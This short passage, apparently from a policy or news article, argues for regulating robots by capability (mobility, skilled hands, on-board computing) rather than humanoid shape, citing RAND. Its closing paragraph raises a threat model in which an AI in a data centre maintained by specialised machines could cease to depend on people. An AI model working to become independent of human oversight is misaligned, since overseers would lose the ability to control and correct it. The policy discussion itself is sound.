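Rules that apply only to humanoids would miss hijacked lorries and drones. They would also miss wheeled robots with skilled hands, which share much of a humanoid's ability to switch jobs after a software update. Regulating by ability would therefore make more sense than regulating by shape. RAND is most worried by the combination of mobility, skilled hands and a powerful on-board computer. A rule based on that combination would cover such a wheeled robot but not a dancing humanoid with simple grippers.

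Even this approach would not cover a data centre that a dozen specialised machines could maintain together. To keep the AI there dependent on people, a regulator would have to check which jobs across the whole site still need a person.
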